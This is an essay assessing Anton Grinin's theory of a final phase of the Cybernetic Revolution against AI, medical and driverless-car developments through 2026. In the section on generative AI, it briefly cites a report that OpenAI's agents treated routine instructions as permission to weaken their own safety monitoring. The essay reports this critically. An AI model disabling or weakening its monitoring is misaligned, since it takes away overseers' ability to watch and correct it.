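In *Борьба за новый мировой порядок в технологическом и военно-технологическом аспектах*, Anton Grinin judges whether the phase has begun by looking for a fast-growing productive sector whose methods spread to other fields. But he gives no figures for how large the sector must be, how fast it must grow or how many fields it must reach, so two people could look at the same economy and reach different conclusions.

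He excludes military production, so battlefield drones would count only once civilian firms used the same methods widely.

A long recession could delay the start of the final phase. Anton Grinin argues that slumps prepare the ground for a new technological paradigm, but that economies adopt one only during an upswing. The technology could therefore be ready years before the phase began. Such a slump is a real possibility. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and that the Bank thought AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system.

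Grinin thinks COVID-19, by contrast, sped up the Cybernetic Revolution. Medicine, biotechnology and computing became more dependent on one another during the pandemic, and lockdowns brought in electronic passes and QR codes that controlled people's movements. He regards these as prototypes of the "socio-technical" systems he expects in government. He does not estimate how many years the pandemic saved, or how long a war or recession might delay the revolution.

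### The authors on generative AI

Leonid and Anton Grinin wrote at length about ChatGPT and its rivals in a two-part article with Igor Grinin of Volgograd State Technical University. In the first part, *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they judged that general AI, able to do most of the tasks a person can, was "still far away", though closer than it had recently seemed. They attributed AI's recent acceleration mainly to enormous spending.

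They saw no new trend comparable with the earlier spread of computers, phones and the internet. Progress on self-driving cars had slowed, the "internet of things" had disappointed, and the digital market was growing more slowly because most people already had a device. They thought this fitted the end of the modernisation phase. In a footnote they conceded that chatbots might be a breakthrough, but doubted that many people would buy them. More than a billion people now use AI, though not all pay for it.

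The second part of *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence*, from September 2024, makes claims that are easier to test. Goldman Sachs had forecast that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7% over ten years, and the authors replied that even 1% would be "optimistic". They rejected forecasts that AI would replace 30 to 50% of jobs by 2030. They expected robots to threaten drivers only "within 30 years", and thought AI's effect on programmers would take decades.

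Grinin and colleagues also insisted that AI will always be a tool under human control. This is hard to reconcile with their theory, which expects systems to make complex decisions almost without people, unless people set the goals and machines choose the means. That division does not always hold. In *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), ABC News reported two cases in which the company's agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

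By 2025 Anton Grinin thought technical progress was already accelerating, most noticeably in AI. He wrote that the pause in innovation was practically over, though he added that there had never been a true pause, only some slowing. In 2017 Grinin and colleagues had expected the pause to end around the 2030s, when the final phase would begin. The pause is now said to be ending several years earlier than that, but the expected start of the final phase hasn't changed.

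Anton Grinin still holds that AI cannot keep driving technical progress alone. He expects it to do so mainly as part of other self-regulating systems, and doubts that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can produce the breakthrough by themselves. But a component can start a revolution. The steam engine was a component of pumps, mills and locomotives, and it is the authors' own model for the invention they are waiting for. AI can also carry out research in the other fields on their list, which no engine could do.

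### Why medicine should lead

The authors base their case for medicine largely on ageing, since countries short of workers will need older people to stay healthy enough to work. Harper lists other criteria that their 2024 book applies to a leading industry. It should meet a basic need, earn high profits, combine easily with other technologies and have plenty of room to grow. They think medicine meets these criteria best. The Industrial Revolution's breakthrough came in the fairly narrow field of cotton, and they expect the next one to come in a branch of medicine they cannot yet identify.

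According to Harper, the book also compares patents in the technologies that were prominent in 1985 with patents in the MANBRIC group. MANBRIC patents kept rising, while patents in the older group fell until 2005, rose for about a decade and then fell again. This supports the idea that innovation has moved towards the seven MANBRIC fields, but computing is one of them, so the comparison gives no reason to expect medicine to lead the rest.

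A chart in Anton Grinin's chapter separates medical technology, pharmaceuticals and biotechnology from computing. It shows each field's growth since 2007 but not its size, and it stops in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared.

Medicine remains Anton Grinin's main scenario, at least for the 2030s and 2040s, but he allows for others. A severe labour shortage and rising wages could start the breakthrough in robotics, as firms use robots in place of missing service workers. Computing and AI could also stay in the lead, perhaps with help from quantum computers. He concedes that a new arms race is already pulling technology in other directions.

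The robotics scenario exposes a weakness in the argument from ageing. A country with too few workers can try to keep older people healthy for longer, but ageing also creates demand for machines to do the work, and buying robots may relieve the shortage sooner.

### Innovation before the 2030s

Grinin's theory allows for few fundamental inventions before the final phase begins. In this respect, AI has advanced faster than the theory suggests.

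The plainest evidence comes from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), LessWrong forum user djbinder found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been solved in a recent six-month period, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. One of the best known concerned the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found OpenAI's solution in 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November.

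In software, AI agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and some projects are far larger. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how Anthropic's model Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days.

AI has also begun to do AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

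Grinin could reply that today's AI is still an improvement of an old invention. It is built on neural networks, and he and his colleagues date the first one to 1957, early in the initial phase of the Cybernetic Revolution. But the steam engine was not new in the final phase of the Industrial Revolution either. Grinin and his colleagues start that phase in 1730, and Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a British mine by 1712.

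Harper's summary of the book makes a distinction that is more helpful to Grinin. Using steam to drain coal mines was a breakthrough in one industry, while using it in factories and transport was revolutionary. AI's achievements in mathematics and programming show that important inventions have arrived before the 2030s, but we have to look at the rest of the economy to know whether they amount to a new phase.

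### Medicine so far

AI has produced solid results in medicine, though on a smaller scale. The best evidence comes from a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues (January 2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, with no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but chance could explain that difference.

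Earlier results from the same trial showed that AI cut the work of reading the scans by 44%, ecancer reported in January 2026. An ageing country with too few doctors would want such a saving. But the AI only assisted radiologists, so the trial is evidence that medical tools are improving, not that medicine can run itself.

AI also designs drugs. One of the first to show promise in patients was rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a 12-week trial in 71 people. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial was too small and short to establish how well the drug works. Being designed by AI also doesn't enable a drug to monitor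 the body and adjust its own effects, which Grinin expects future treatments to do.

AI has gone much further towards working without people in software than in medicine, which counts against the order they forecast. It doesn't contradict their dates for medicine, because they don't expect its breakthrough until the 2030s or the first steps towards modifying human biology until the 2040s.

### Driverless cars, productivity and jobs

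Driverless taxis are the clearest case of autonomy outside software. In 2024 the three Grinins thought self-driving cars had stalled. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*). Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

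The cars still have trouble with unusual situations. On 11 November California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides across the United States, for the second time that year, but kept carrying passengers on city streets. Even so, driverless cars have become a real transport business well within the 30 years the Grinins allowed.

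Effects on the wider economy are much harder to find. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised United States GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock-market boom. These gains come from spending on AI, whereas a production revolution would increase what people produce by using it. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

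So far this favours the Grinins' cautious 1% over Goldman Sachs's 7%. But their figure was for the whole world over a decade, of which only about two years have passed. Many of the most capable agents appeared in 2026, and productivity statistics could take years to reflect them.

The Grinins' scepticism about mass job losses has also held up. HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) that unemployment in the United States was 4.0% in November 2026. Replacing even 30% of jobs by 2030 would require a very abrupt change.

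AI may already be affecting young people's employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, August 2026). In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total employment has not noticeably dropped (Banque de France, *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, October 2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring (reported by Head Topics in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

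Grinin and colleagues expected AI to displace less skilled workers first, and the American and French results roughly fit this if beginners count as less skilled. The forecasters' timing for programmers looks much too slow. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*, October 2026). The company still employs engineers, but they increasingly direct and check Claude's work instead of writing code line by line.

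### Early start or late preparation?

Someone who thinks the final phase has already begun could cite Anton Grinin's criterion almost word for word in support. The sector he describes may be fairly small, and AI-driven software development is already larger than that. It is growing extremely fast, and the same methods have reached mathematics and cancer screening. If AI takes over more of its own research, it could soon speed up work in biology, materials and robotics, which is how a new paradigm would form.

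Grinin's phase proportions allow the final phase to begin in the late 2020s, so an early start would not contradict them. AI companies have also not waited for poorer countries and political institutions to catch up.

People are still involved in work done with AI, which suggests that we are still preparing for the final phase. Engineers supervise Claude's research, and radiologists read scans alongside AI. Waymo's cars do drive themselves, but they make up a tiny part of transport. Grinin and his co-authors also expect self-regulating systems to spread through medicine, farming and environmental protection, where there is little sign yet of large-scale systems that run themselves. If a new kind of production were already spreading quickly through the economy, Furman should have found clearer gains in productivity.

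Anton Grinin himself makes a similar argument. He regards AI, robots and drones as technologies from earlier stages that are now developing at their fastest, and calls them forerunners of the age of self-regulating systems.

I find the early case convincing for software and weak for the economy as a whole.

Software already has a fast-growing sector of the kind Anton Grinin describes, but its methods have only begun to change how other industries work. He doesn't say how far those methods must spread before the final phase begins, so he could accept these facts and still date its start to the 2030s.

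### A faster forecast from a co-author

Korotayev, who shares the forecast of a final phase lasting into the 2070s, has also co-written a much faster one. In *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity*, Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025) expect AI to reach the human level by 2027–2029, with a probability "close to one". They then expect 15 to 20 years in which human evolution could take different paths. This period would end between 2042 and 2049, at least two decades before the Cybernetic Revolution is due to finish.

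They are confident because those years match the "singularity" on curves fitted to evolutionary turning points. But such a curve cannot show what will happen at its limit, or that AI will be the cause. AI's recent record is a much better reason to take the late 2020s seriously.

The two forecasts can both be right if human-level AI arrives soon but takes decades to spread. Hospitals, farms and governments would have to buy the systems, change their rules and learn to trust them, and some people would resist. The 2070s date would then reflect how slowly institutions change. That date becomes harder to defend if AI can also do much of the work of redesigning factories, testing treatments and building robots, since these are among the tasks that made earlier production revolutions slow.
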